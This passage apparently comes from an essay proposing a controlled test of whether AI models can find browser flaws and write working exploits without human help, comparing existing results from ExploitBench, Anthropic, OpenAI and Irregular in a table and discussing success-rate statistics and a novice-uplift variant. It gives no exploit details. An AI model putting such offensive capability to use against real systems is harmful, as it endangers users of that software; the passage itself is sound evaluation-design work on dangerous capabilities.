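A convincing test would use the current version of a major browser on a current operating system, with every defence turned on. The model would have to find the flaws itself, with no human help once the test began. A team of human experts would get the same task, practice machines, budget and time limit, for example $100,000 and 30 days.

Each side would then hand in a web page. A referee would open each page once on each of 50 computers, which would vary in hardware, settings and security software and which neither side would have seen. An attempt would succeed only if the page wrote a random number chosen by the referee somewhere the browser can't normally write. The organisers would report every flaw to the software's makers and publish the full records once users had the fixes.

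The existing results each meet some of these conditions.

| Condition | ExploitBench | Anthropic's page that reached the kernel | OpenAI's browser chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current software, all defences on | No, old versions of V8 without the process sandbox | Yes, according to Anthropic | Apparently, though OpenAI doesn't name the browser |
| Flaws unknown to the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Machines it has not seen | No, though the grader rearranged memory | Not stated | Not stated |
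| No human help | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Fixed budget | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Human team on the same task | No | No | No |

Irregular's browser task doesn't meet the first condition, because the company switched off the sandbox.

The organisers would need to run the test many times. A model with a true success rate of about 26% would still fail ten times in a row about one time in 20 (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), so a handful of failures would not show that AI can't do the job. A single well-documented success would show that it can, but showing that it matches the human team would take a similar success rate at the same cost. Even a clear win would only show that the model beat the experts who took part.

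A second version could give both sides a newly published fix, which is probably what BlueMoon's developer started from. A third could test whether AI lets more people become attackers. It would give people who have never written an exploit a model with its normal safeguards on, and compare them with similar people who have no AI.
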